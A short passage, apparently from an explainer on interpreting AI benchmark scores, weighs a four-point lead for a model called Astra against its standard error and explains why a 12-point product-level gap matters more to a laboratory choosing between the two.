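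Astra's four-point lead is close to the standard error, so a researcher asking which underlying model is better at science should treat Astra as probably, but not certainly, better. A laboratory choosing between the two products can put more weight on the 12 points, because its scientists would encounter the same filters. It should still try both models on a few of its own tasks, with the harness and effort level it intends to pay for.
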